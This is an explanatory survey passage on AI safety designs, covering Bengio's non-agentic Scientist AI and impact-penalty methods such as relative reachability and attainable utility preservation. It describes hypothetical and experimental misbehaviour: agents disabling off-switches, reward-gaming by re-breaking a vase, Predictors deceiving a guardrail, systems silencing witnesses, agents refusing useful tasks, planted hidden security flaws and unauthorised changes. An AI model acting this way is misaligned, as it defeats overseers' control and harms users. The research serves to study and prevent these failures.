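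Whether a system is a predictor or an agent depends partly on what people connect it to. The 2025 paper counts a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and counts a classifier trained only to fit its data as having no goals. But a critic of the paper pointed out that a classifier could rate chess moves by quality, and would become a chess player as soon as its ratings were used to choose moves.

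The original design has two components. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability of an answer *Y* to a question *X*. The weight of each theory, known as its Bayesian posterior probability, depends on how well the theory explains the data and how briefly someone could write it down:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−L(T))

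Here *T* is a theory, *D* is the data and L(T) is the theory's length in bits, so each extra bit halves its weight. The answer is the average of what all the theories predict:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

Suppose two theories explain a new drug's test results equally well. The shorter one implies that the drug is harmless. The other is three bits longer and implies a 90 per cent chance of liver damage. Their weights are 8/9 and 1/9, so the system should report a 10 per cent chance of damage. A system that used only the best theory would report no danger.

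A given prior and data set determine one correct probability for each question, so the predictor has no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. A real network can only approximate that probability, although more computing power should bring it closer. In 2025 Bengio's team noted that researchers had tried the proposed methods only in narrow fields, on theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate. The team also left open which language to use for measuring a theory's length, a choice that affects every answer.

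### "Someone claimed X" and "X is true"

Ordinary language models learn by predicting human text, and people often write to persuade, flatter or deceive. A model that imitates them may pick up their aims as well as their knowledge. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose to prevent this by rewriting the training data, a step they call contextualisation.

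The rewritten data contain two kinds of record, each with its own syntax. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements go in as facts. Almost everything else goes in as a "communication act", a record that a source made a statement at a particular time. For example, the data can truthfully record that Ptolemy wrote "The Sun revolves around the Earth", even though his claim is false. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, the system would learn more about the people making them without having to accept the claims as true.

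The system still has to learn about facts that nobody has recorded as facts. Whenever it tries to explain why someone claimed X, a component called the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible causes. The network, called the Predictor, then has to give that statement a probability. Bengio and colleagues expect true statements to do well as explanations because one fact can account for many reports. If chemists in several countries report the same melting point, the simplest explanation is usually that the substance melts at that temperature.

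However, a widespread misconception can also explain many similar reports. Measurements can distinguish truth from misconception in chemistry, but they are scarcer in history or psychology. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio acknowledged that for most topics of interest the data contain only what people have said. The 2026 paper assumes, subject to testing, that the factual syntax will keep its intended meaning in such fields. If this assumption is wrong, someone who asks what is true may get an estimate of what people tend to say.

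The Explainer can also suggest steps in an argument, such as a proof sketch, and the Predictor estimates how likely each step is to be true. Fornasiere and colleagues think the Explainer can therefore be creative, and even misleading, as long as the Predictor stays neutral.

### Consequence invariance

Even a Predictor trained on clean data could learn to influence events if training rewarded it for doing so. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict its World Cup results. The player could predict a defeat and then lose on purpose. To remove this incentive, Bengio and colleagues require training to be consequence-invariant, meaning it must not favour a Predictor for the effects its answers would have.

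The rule covers the training objective, the way the network is updated and the choice between saved versions of it. Developers may not keep the version that proved most accurate in use, because its answers might have caused the outcomes they predicted. They also may not reward effects that they only expect. The Predictor learns from a fixed data set, and later results can be used only in a new training run. It can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, but training corrects it only for forecasting them badly, not for causing one effect instead of another.

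The formal definition uses a shuffle, σ, which rearranges possible futures while leaving the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A Predictor *Q* is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every permitted shuffle and every question that remains expressible after it. A Predictor that favoured one future over an equally likely one would break this rule, because swapping the two would change its answers. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact Bayesian posterior obeys it. An untrained network almost certainly does not, so they ask only that the training process treat shuffled futures alike.

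In their example, a counter starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the Predictor's published forecast, as long as the forecast lies between 25 and 75 per cent, so any forecast in that range is self-confirming. A Predictor could steer the counter towards +10 by forecasting 75 per cent when it is below 10 and 25 per cent when it is above. Swapping left and right is a permitted shuffle here, so the forecasts for a step to the right at +3 and at −3 must add up to 100 per cent. The steering strategy breaks this rule because it gives 75 per cent at both places.

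Steering towards zero is still allowed, because it gives 25 per cent at +3 and 75 per cent at −3. Consequence invariance therefore rules out some hidden goals but not those that look the same after every permitted shuffle. Bengio and colleagues have not yet worked out how much protection this leaves in a realistic world, or exactly how the formal definition relates to the practical ban on rewarding consequences.

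### Why a dangerous Predictor should be rare

Even an honest Predictor could help someone do harm, so a guardrail checks each answer before releasing it. The designers specify a harmful event *H*. The Predictor estimates its probability if the system releases the answer *q*, and again if it releases nothing. The difference is measured in log-odds:

Δ = logit Q(H | release q) − logit Q(H | release nothing)

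where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). If Δ reaches a chosen threshold, the system withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent, and the chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm at 30 per cent. If the chance of harm were otherwise 1 per cent, Δ would be about 3.7, meaning that the answer had multiplied the odds of harm by about 42.

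The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, so a deceptive Predictor could get past it by understating the danger. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, its answers together raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a set limit. They argue that training is very unlikely to produce such a Predictor, because to cause serious harm it would have to understate the danger in a coordinated way across many answers.

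To make this precise, they sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the correct posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. At every step of training, then,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

The proof is that, within each band, the dangerous share after training is at most C times its original value, and so at most C × R. The average over the bands cannot be higher. For example, if no band started with more than one dangerous Predictor in a trillion, and training raised that share at most a thousandfold, the chance of ending up with one would be at most one in a billion. These numbers are invented, and nobody can yet calculate C or R for a real system.

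The argument for a small R is that many errors would have to occur together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, each over 100 critical turns of conversation. If 1 per cent of Predictors in a band would wrongly approve any given turn, and the errors were independent, the share that approved all 10,000 turns would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, makes a similar estimate for Go. If one move in a hundred is good enough at each of 100 turns, random play finds a winning sequence with probability 10^−200.

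Bengio and colleagues stress that the chatbot figures are only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the tiny number in the illustration comes entirely from assuming independence. A Predictor that wrongly believed emotional dependence to be harmless might make the same mistake on every turn. If 1 per cent of Predictors in the band shared that belief, the dangerous share could be close to 1 per cent. They answer that such a belief would conflict with much else the Predictor has learned, and so should be rare among Predictors with a low loss. That may well be true of crude mistakes, but is less clear for subtle ones.

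A more general argument that harmful Predictors are rare uses geometry. A Predictor can answer an enormous number of questions, but a particular harm depends on errors in relatively few of them. If errors were spread evenly in all directions, very few Predictors would have errors concentrated where they could do that harm. The argument is weaker if the harmful errors barely affect the training loss, because many Predictors with the same loss could then contain them. Bengio and colleagues therefore also require training to give substantial weight to questions about safety.

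Being rare before training does not make dangerous predictors unlikely after it, because training is designed to find rare networks. Strong Go players are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training finds them because it rewards winning. The argument therefore depends mostly on C. Consequence invariance removes any direct reward for being dangerous, but danger could still be linked to something that training does reward, such as skill at modelling how people plan and deceive. Bengio and colleagues accept that such accidental links could exist but argue that they should be weak.

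### What the result depends on

The bound requires only that C is finite and, as a technical condition, that training cannot reach Predictors that had no chance of arising at the start. It is reassuring only if C × R is small. For anyone who doubts that, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result, which is that with enough computing power the Predictor approaches the exact posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior. This result requires no assumption about C, but it does not cover a Predictor whose training stops early, as all real training does.

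Several further conditions decide whether the posterior is a safe target:

- The prior has to be neutral and broad enough to include a correct theory of the world. The future must also follow the same causal laws as the past.
- The data must be informative, and nobody may have selected them to steer the system's answers. If they contain no sign of a hazard, an honest Predictor will miss it too.
- The training objective must have the posterior as its only optimum.
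- The guardrail must be good enough when it uses the exact posterior. Many answers that each add an acceptable risk could add up to an unacceptable one, so checking them one by one does not guarantee this.
- The designers must have specified the right harmful event, and withholding an answer must be the safe choice. That often holds for a question about toxins, but not for a warning about an epidemic.
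- Any choice made outside the Predictor, for instance between two self-confirming answers, must follow explicit rules that people can audit.

The guarantee covers the danger from hidden goals in a single Predictor. It does not cover unintentional mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between several Predictors.

The 2026 paper contains no experiments, and there are no results from a Scientist AI trained at scale. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the team has proposed experiments to test them. One would give the system the same claim in both kinds of syntax, then in paraphrase and translation, to see whether the factual form keeps its meaning. Another would train many networks and search narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. This test could refute the claim that R is small by finding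 many dangerous networks, but it could not prove the claim, because the search might miss them.

### Would its predictions be accurate?

The 2025 design allowed the system to make predictions about an imaginary world in which it did not exist or had no influence. Critics replied that its answers, like a counterfactual oracle's, would then be less accurate once people acted on them. Even the electricity, chips and staff it used would have been put to other uses in that world.

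The 2026 version largely answers this by treating each published prediction as an event with effects of its own. The Predictor estimates what would happen if the system announced a given figure *q*, and the surrounding software, called the scaffold, looks for a self-confirming figure:

q = Q(y | x, do(announce q))

The term "do" means the figure is set from outside, so announcing it changes beliefs about the future but not about the past. For company 20 in the profit-forecasting experiment, the answer would be 10.5. For Heitzig's start-up founder, 10, 80 and 90 per cent would all qualify, so the scaffold would need a rule for choosing between them. It might pick the figure with the lowest predicted risk of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the one that commits least to any particular outcome, which would presumably be 80 per cent. Either way, the choice still affects her future,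 but it follows a rule that people can inspect and dispute.

The method works only if the Predictor is right about the effects of announcements that nobody has made. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. The 2026 paper suggests creating small artificial cases in which predictions change outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

Critics also doubt that a system can learn cause and effect without doing experiments, since two things can occur together without either causing the other. This limits the system but does not make it unworkable, because the training data include the results of many experiments that people have already done, and the scaffold can run searches or simulations. The 2025 paper also proposes using the system's probabilities to design new experiments for people to carry out. But a competitor's AI that runs its own experiments and learns from them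 directly may improve faster.

### Could goals emerge anyway?

A Predictor good enough to forecast what people will do must contain detailed models of agents. Some critics fear that the Predictor could itself become an agent, or that selecting for accuracy could produce a network that pursues accuracy as a goal. Such a network might influence the world in ways that change its next round of training data.

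The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, and the current training run gives it no credit for affecting later data. This should produce much less pressure towards agency than training an AI on the long-term results of its actions. However, researchers don't yet understand neural networks well enough to rule out goals that appear by accident. The theorem does not cover selection between training runs. If a developer kept the training methods whose Predictors had proved most useful to customers, the consequences of those Predictors' answers would influence which methods the developer used next.

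A hidden goal would matter less if people could find out everything the system had learned. Getting an AI to report this reliably is called the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Bengio's partial answer is that, in the limit of enough data and computing power, the Predictor's confident answers should be trustworthy, though it may fail to report something it could have deduced. A user can then rely on "true" or "false" and treat "unknown" as a reason for caution. Future harm is rarely certain either way, so the user asks instead whether the correct probability of harm is below some threshold, which is a mathematical question with a definite answer.

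Bengio told an audience in 2025 that he could not completely rule out that the words in the system's explanations would drift from their ordinary meanings. If they did, a Predictor could honestly answer a different question from the one the user meant to ask. The 2026 paper concedes that ELK is still only partly solved, because a network may contain information that it cannot express in words.

### Cost and delay

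Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours in 2026, reports the criticism that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because leading AI systems are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. Bengio replies that it need not cost more than current systems, since it can use the same raw data, similar networks and most of the same training methods. He does not expect developing it to take a decade.

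Even at the same cost, somebody would have to pay for another training run on the scale of the leading models, because Bengio and colleagues do not want to start from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate people. LawZero's short-term plan in 2025 was nevertheless to adapt an existing model as a guardrail for other AI systems. This would be quicker and could be useful, but the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare depends on starting from a randomly initialised network. The case for safety is therefore weaker for the adapted model, which is the version most likely to be ready in time.

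Delay would also make Scientist AI less useful as a guardrail. According to the 2025 paper, a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, or that AI could find ways round it. A Scientist AI a year behind the leading agents might still catch their careless mistakes, but it would be much less reliable against deliberate deception.

### Using the Predictor inside an agent

Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not prevent someone from using the Predictor as part of an agent. The 2025 paper explains that a user could easily do this by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, having a program carry out each answer, and feeding the results into the next question. The Predictor could answer every question honestly while the combined system pursued whatever goal the user chose.

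LawZero now plans to build agents, partly because customers want them. In the interview, Bengio described asking the Predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and using the answers to choose what to do. This is the calculation that Karnofsky's tools and agents had in common, except that safety is now part of what the system tries to achieve. It also brings back the danger of maximising, because a search through enough possible actions will tend to find those that the Predictor wrongly rates as safe. As a defence, Bengio proposes that the Predictor estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the agent can reject actions for which those answers are unreliable. The 2026 theorem does not cover such agents.

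Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict public access to prevent misuse. Users could ask only factual questions, not how an agent such as an expert chemist would carry out a task. Another copy of the system would block questions whose answers were likely to cause serious harm. An operator with full access could remove these limits without retraining the Predictor. Bengio's team accepted in 2025 that technical measures alone could not prevent misuse or stop people from turning the system into an agent, and called for regulation and international treaties.

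## Reduced-impact AI: penalising changes to the world

The guarantees for Scientist AI end where someone uses its predictions to choose actions. Reduced-impact AI is a design for systems that do act. Its builders give it an ordinary goal, such as filtering spam, and make it lose points for changing the world. Armstrong and Levinstein write its utility function as

U = u − μR

where *u* rewards the task, *R* measures the system's impact and μ (the Greek letter mu) sets the price of impact.

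The reward *u* needs an upper limit that the system can nearly reach without much effort. If *u* counted paperclips and had no limit, covering the planet with factories could produce enough reward to outweigh any fixed penalty. If *u* instead levels off at 1 after a thousand paperclips, a small workshop can get almost all of the reward, and more factories would increase the impact but add almost no reward.

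### The world without the AI

Measuring an AI's impact means comparing the world with a baseline, which somebody has to define. Armstrong and Levinstein choose the world in which the attempt to switch the AI on failed. They suggest sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. *X* stands for the signal getting through and ¬*X* for the gas blocking it. The AI compares the futures it expects given *X* with those it expects given ¬*X*. This works however small the chance of a blocked signal is, so the builders almost always get a working machine. But if the machine failed to start, its engineers would probably try again, and the baseline world would soon contain the AI too. Armstrong and Levinstein mention possible fixes but don't work them out.

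Every action changes the world in some way. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice, and she beats Bob. The result matters a great deal, but almost any small event could have swung it, so Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count the breakfast as high impact. They look for changes that someone could have predicted from knowing that the AI was on.

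### How to measure impact

Their first measure describes each possible world by an enormous list of miscellaneous facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same list count as the same world, a simplification known as coarse-graining. If V_w is the list for world *w*, the penalty is

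R = max |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

which is the largest change in the probability of any list, so it lies between 0 and 1.

Armstrong and Levinstein want the impact measure to cover millions or billions of variables, so that an AI cannot gain much power without disturbing some of them. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only estimates them. Their definitions can be rough, so "closing prices" could mean whatever signal comes down a certain wire. The builders must leave out anything too close to the machine, such as its own electricity use, though they could include the electricity use of the whole county. The measure also has to stop the AI before it takes control of the world, because after that it could set every variable to its expected value.

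Taking the maximum creates another gap. Suppose a million lists are equally likely without the AI, and a different million are equally likely with it. The two sets of futures don't overlap, yet no list's probability has changed by more than one in a million, so *R* is almost zero. The formula detects an AI that forces the world into one particular state but misses one that spreads probability across many new states. Adding up all the differences would detect both, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions of their rule.

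A second measure is based on how much it matters to know that the AI was on:

R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

Here u′ ranges over a large set of utility functions and *S* over collections of other facts about the world. For example, a fishing company and a conservationist want different things from the sea, but the AI's impact on both is low if learning that it had run would not change either's expectations much. The set of utility functions has to cover roughly everything people might care about. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that a superintelligence could choose the set, but that would require trusting one superintelligence in order to restrain another.

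The third measure treats an AI's impact as low if it is hard to detect. Similarly, a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace probably had little impact. The measure uses an ideal reasoner who tries to tell whether the AI was switched on by examining the world fifty years after its start date, one random piece of data at a time. If the AI rebuilt the planet, the reasoner needs very little data. If it did very little, the reasoner needs a large share of the data before the evidence favours one answer by ten to one. Armstrong and Levinstein set *R* equal to that share, but *R* would have to be reversed to work as a penalty, because it is larger when the AI has less impact.

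All these measures depend on the AI's own estimates. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) points out that a system could therefore lower its penalty by changing its model of the world until its plans appeared harmless. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that a system committed to low impact would aim for its future versions to share the commitment, but they don't find this fully reassuring.

The choice of variables also has to reflect what people care about. Naiff and Goel describe an AI which calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. Naiff and Goel still think that defining a suitable measure is easier than teaching a machine all human values, because people agree more about which changes are big than about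 which are good. They note that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland a big change. Where people disagree about the size of a change, the builders can use the highest estimate, which only makes the AI somewhat less useful.

### Setting the price of impact

The obvious way to choose μ is to start with a value so high that the system does nothing, then lower it until the system does something useful. To see when this works, suppose a system has three options, with invented values for u and R: do nothing (u = 0, R = 0), do its job modestly (u = 0.9, R = 0.01), or take over the world to make certain the job gets done (u = 1, R = 0.9).

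The modest plan beats doing nothing if 0.9 − 0.01μ is above zero, so μ must be below 90. It beats the takeover if 0.9 − 0.01μ is greater than 1 − 0.9μ, so μ must be above about 0.11. This safe range is very wide, and builders who started with μ above 90 and lowered it would reach the modest plan long before the takeover.

But people may notice the success. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the mere fact that an AI had done something might affect economic policy, philosophy and the future of AI research. If the news raises the modest plan's *R* to 0.85, the plan beats doing nothing only when μ is below about 1.06 and beats the takeover only when μ is above 2, so no value of μ satisfies both conditions.

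| μ | Do nothing | Modest plan, unnoticed | Modest plan, in the news | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | −0.1 | −84.1 | −89 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.8 | −7.6 | −8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.899 | 0.815 | 0.91 |

If news is unavoidable, the system does nothing until μ falls to about 1.11 and then takes over. Armstrong and Levinstein make the same point without calculating a threshold, warning that a million small reductions might have no effect and the next might be dangerous. Naiff and Goel add that the builders might not recognise the dangerous range, since the machine may foresee long-term effects that they cannot.

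### Letting the useful effects through

Builders know much more about the effect they want than about all the effects they fear. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore propose exempting the wanted effect from the penalty. In the simplest version, the AI may send one message, *O*. A backup device sends a random message if the AI stays off, so that any message could appear in either world. The penalty then compares worlds that contain the same message:

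R = max |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

If the message is a recipe for a cancer drug, the AI incurs no penalty for the patients who recover, because the same recipe would have cured them if it had come from the backup. It is still penalised for copying itself onto the hospital's computers. The exemption also covers any harm the message does, so the message can be as dangerous as an oracle's answer, but the design leaves the builders with only one channel to worry about.

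A stricter version exempts one particular success from the penalty. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, or a random selector picks one if the AI is off. A year later, the owners announce whether the chosen stock did better than all the others. A random choice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of this. The penalty compares only worlds in which the owners announce a success, so the AI can make success much more likely without being penalised for it. But the world in which its choice wins has to resemble one in which a random choice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a "probability pump", because it raises the chance of something that could have happened anyway.

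The announcement would be a terrible goal, since an AI could bring it about by threatening the owners. It is much safer as a condition, because the comparison world has no AI to make threats, so the announcement almost certainly means that the stock did well.

The method works poorly for the feats people might want a superintelligence to perform. Naiff and Goel cite Yudkowsky's task of putting two strawberries, identical down to the cells, on a plate and doing nothing else. A random device would practically never achieve this. A world in which it did would be so strange that keeping the real world similar to it would offer little protection. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore ask that the chance of success without the AI not be too low.

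### Relative reachability

Researchers then built versions simple enough to run. At DeepMind, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, used gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves from square to square and pushes objects. At each step the agent receives

reward − β × d(s; s′)

where *s* is the state of the board, s′ is the baseline state, *d* measures the deviation between them and β does the work of μ. The reward for making an omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, but saving a few steps should not outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase.

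Earlier methods measured how hard it would be to return to the baseline. Once the agent has done anything irreversible, that penalty is at its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead measures how many other states the agent has put out of reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(reach(s′; y) − reach(s; y), 0)

Here *N* is the number of possible states, *y* runs through all of them, and reach(s; y) is 1 if the agent is already in *y*, less if *y* is further away, and 0 if the agent can never get there. In one test, a box blocks the way to the goal. The short route pushes it permanently into a corner, while a longer route pushes it aside. If the short route made 50 of 100 states unreachable and the longer route made 5 unreachable, the penalties would be 0.5 and 0.05. Agents with the new measure took the longer route, while agents with the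 older one pushed the box into the corner.

The choice of baseline mattered as much as the measure. In one test, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carried a dish towards a hungry customer. Agents that compared the world with its starting state took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change. Agents that compared the world with one in which they had never acted left the dish alone, since the customer would have eaten it anyway.

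This "inaction" baseline failed in another test, which rewarded the agent for saving a vase from falling off a belt. Some agents took the vase off, collected the reward and then put it back on the belt to break, because the vase was broken in the baseline world. A stepwise baseline fixed this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalised for the rescue once and gains nothing by undoing it.

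### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured impact by the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random. Q_i(s, a) is the most it could expect to earn on goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent's reward is

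R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

where R(s, a) is the reward for the task and λ is the price of impact. Suppose there are two extra goals, worth 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing. An action that changes these values to 7 and 8 has a total effect of 5, which is 5/16 of the original total. With λ at 0.67, it costs about 0.21.

The designers don't need to know which goal they should have given the agent. Breaking expensive equipment, for example, makes many goals harder to achieve, and the right one is probably among them. The formula also penalises gains in the agent's ability to achieve goals, so it discourages the agent from collecting power.

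Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds. An agent passed if it reached the best outcome, which meant that it:

- did not push a crate into a corner
- did not bump into a person
- did not disable its off-switch
- did not put a rescued vase back on the belt
- did not block a pallet on its way to someone

| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
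| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Five random goals were enough to prevent side effects in the crate test. But the off-switch result depended on planning several steps ahead with a perfect model of the board, and the version without a planning model disabled the switch. If an agent compares only the next step, the penalty for disabling the switch now rather than waiting is small, because the agent could still disable it a moment later. In a simple case with the settings Turner and colleagues used, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 point under the one-step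 comparison and 250 points under a comparison with shutdown.

The same experiments include a small case of the μ problem. Reaching the goal square earned 1 point but ended the episode, which made every extra goal unattainable. The penalty for finishing was exactly λ, so agents never finished the task when λ was above 1.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved their experiments to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. A single extra goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration, was enough to reduce the damage to existing patterns. Across four tasks, the penalised agents caused 28, 39, 63 and about 75 per cent of the side effects that ordinary agents caused. They earned more reward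 than ordinary agents on two tasks, about the same on one and less on the fourth. When the penalty was large enough, the agents stopped moving. A cruder penalty on every changed cell prevented more damage in two of the tasks where little changed by itself, but it usually left the agent with no reward where new cells kept appearing.

### Work on language-model agents

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that impact measures still suit only fairly simple environments, because they require the agent to observe the state of the world. An agent that handles email and software cannot fully observe that state, let alone calculate which states it could reach. Researchers have recently replaced these calculations with estimates or narrower penalties.

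Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies AUP to what the agent believes about the world. Low impact is one of five separate values, ranked below deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth, but above doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a serious loss on a higher value. In a one-round game where the agent can act, wait for approval or shut down, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits, tells the truth and has no measured impact. A second theorem puts an upper limit on the chance of failure over many rounds if the agent learns each value accurately enough.

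Ranking impact above the task is like setting a very high μ. The agent can do useful work only if the changes people want barely count as impact, so the hard part becomes choosing the extra goals. Nayebi also says that current ways of estimating honesty and impact work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), but that agents working for hours with tools will need much richer data.

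There has been more progress on setting the price of impact. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it while the system runs. A strong AI proposes several actions, and a panel of weaker AIs scores each of them. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action. After each choice, the weight on the penalty changes:

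new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is 1 if the action was a violation and 0 if it was not, α is the rate of violations the operator will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, each violation raises λ by 0.285 and each safe action lowers it by 0.015, so 19 safe actions cancel one violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate cannot exceed α, whatever situations arise, as long as the default action is safe and the panel can distinguish it from the other actions.

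They tested the method on 300 real software problems. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three repairs for each problem, and half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten reviewers based on a smaller model scored the repairs.

| Rule for choosing a repair | Problems solved | Repairs with a hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most thorough | 29.0% | 55.0% |
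| Adjusted penalty, 25% target | 19.7% | 21.0% |
| Adjusted penalty, 5% target | 14.3% | 5.0% |
| Always the most minimal | 12.0% | 0.0% |

The method met the 5 per cent target, but kept only about 2 of the 17 percentage points that the thorough repairs added. It also learns from violations after they happen, so it does not protect against a takeover, which would leave nobody to adjust the weight. Overman and Bayati say it is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

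Other recent penalties cover particular kinds of harm. *RLVP* (2026) penalised destructive actions that a program could check. Its agents took these actions one-sixth as often as agents trained on results alone, and they issued more productive commands. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a less favourable trade-off among agents that did one another favours. Penalising favours that hurt an absent team reduced the harmful share from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent in cases designed as traps, but the agents also granted fewer favours. These methods are useful for known dangers, but they rely on the growing list of forbidden harms that Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to avoid.

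As *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes, researchers have mostly looked for side effects when they evaluate language-model agents. In one such evaluation, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 models each performed 201 office tasks, and 15.2 per cent of the runs included a change the user had not authorised. The rate was 12.8 per cent even among runs that achieved the user's goal. The best model made unauthorised changes in 5.5 per cent of its runs and the worst in 25.9 per cent. Many violations came from guessing, such as forwarding one of two emails with the same subject without asking which one the user meant. The test measures whether the user authorised a change, not how large its impact was, so it counts a wrongly forwarded email that barely affects the world but not an authorised action that could change it enormously.

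### Hard cases

A reduced-impact AI asked to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth would refuse, because saving the Earth would make the world very different from the baseline, in which the asteroid hits. (Armstrong and Levinstein would split the aiming between two AIs that each plan as if the other were off.) Relative reachability does better here, because it penalises only losses, and a healthy planet leaves more states within reach than a ruined one. But in experiments by Krakovna and colleagues and by Turner and colleagues, penalising only losses also led agents to disable their off-switches, because staying on doesn't reduce an agent's options. Penalising gains as well made AUP agents accept shutdown, but would also make them let the asteroid hit. Neither rule distinguishes saving the Earth from avoiding shutdown, because both actions leave the agent with more options than it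 has in the baseline.

A penalty can also give a system reason to preserve the status quo by force. A powerful version of the sushi agent, with the starting state as its baseline, would try to stop every irreversible change, including births and elections. The "never switched on" baseline permits those changes but rewards secrecy. In the invented example above, news of the success raised *R* from 0.01 to 0.85. At μ = 10, keeping the news quiet avoids a penalty of 8.4 points, while the whole task is worth at most 1. The system would have a strong reason to deceive or silence anyone who noticed its work, if doing so changed the world less than the news would.

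It might even undo a good result. Suppose a system has cured a cancer patient who dies in the baseline world. Once it has collected its reward, her survival still counts as impact, so it would score better if she died. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive, but Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that it also removes the incentive for an agent to undo the harmful effects of its own actions. Suppose an agent leaves a house to go shopping, and wind through the open door could knock over a vase. If the agent looks ahead, it is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards does not reduce the penalty.

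To tell the cases apart, the agent has to know that curing the patient is the purpose of its task and opening the door is only a means. One proposal is to keep rewarding the agent as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that this would give the agent a new reason to resist being switched off.

Doing nothing can be an unsafe baseline. If the agent is driving on a motorway, doing nothing causes a crash. Krakovna and colleagues add that on a winding road the agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because in the baseline the car crashes anyway. The designers could use a safe driving policy as the baseline, but they would need a different policy for every job. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a more general reference point, an agent that always hands the decision to a person, which Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2021 for judging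 an agent's performance. This might suit a car with a driver, but it would hardly suit a machine that acts faster than people can.

The penalty may be harder to use with a more intelligent AI. In a chaotic world, almost any action eventually changes a great deal. Armstrong and Levinstein rely partly on the AI being unable to predict those changes, which keeps its estimate of *R* low. Lindner and colleagues warn that an AI with better foresight would predict large consequences from everything it did. It would then do nothing, unless its builders lowered the penalty so far that it no longer prevented real harm.

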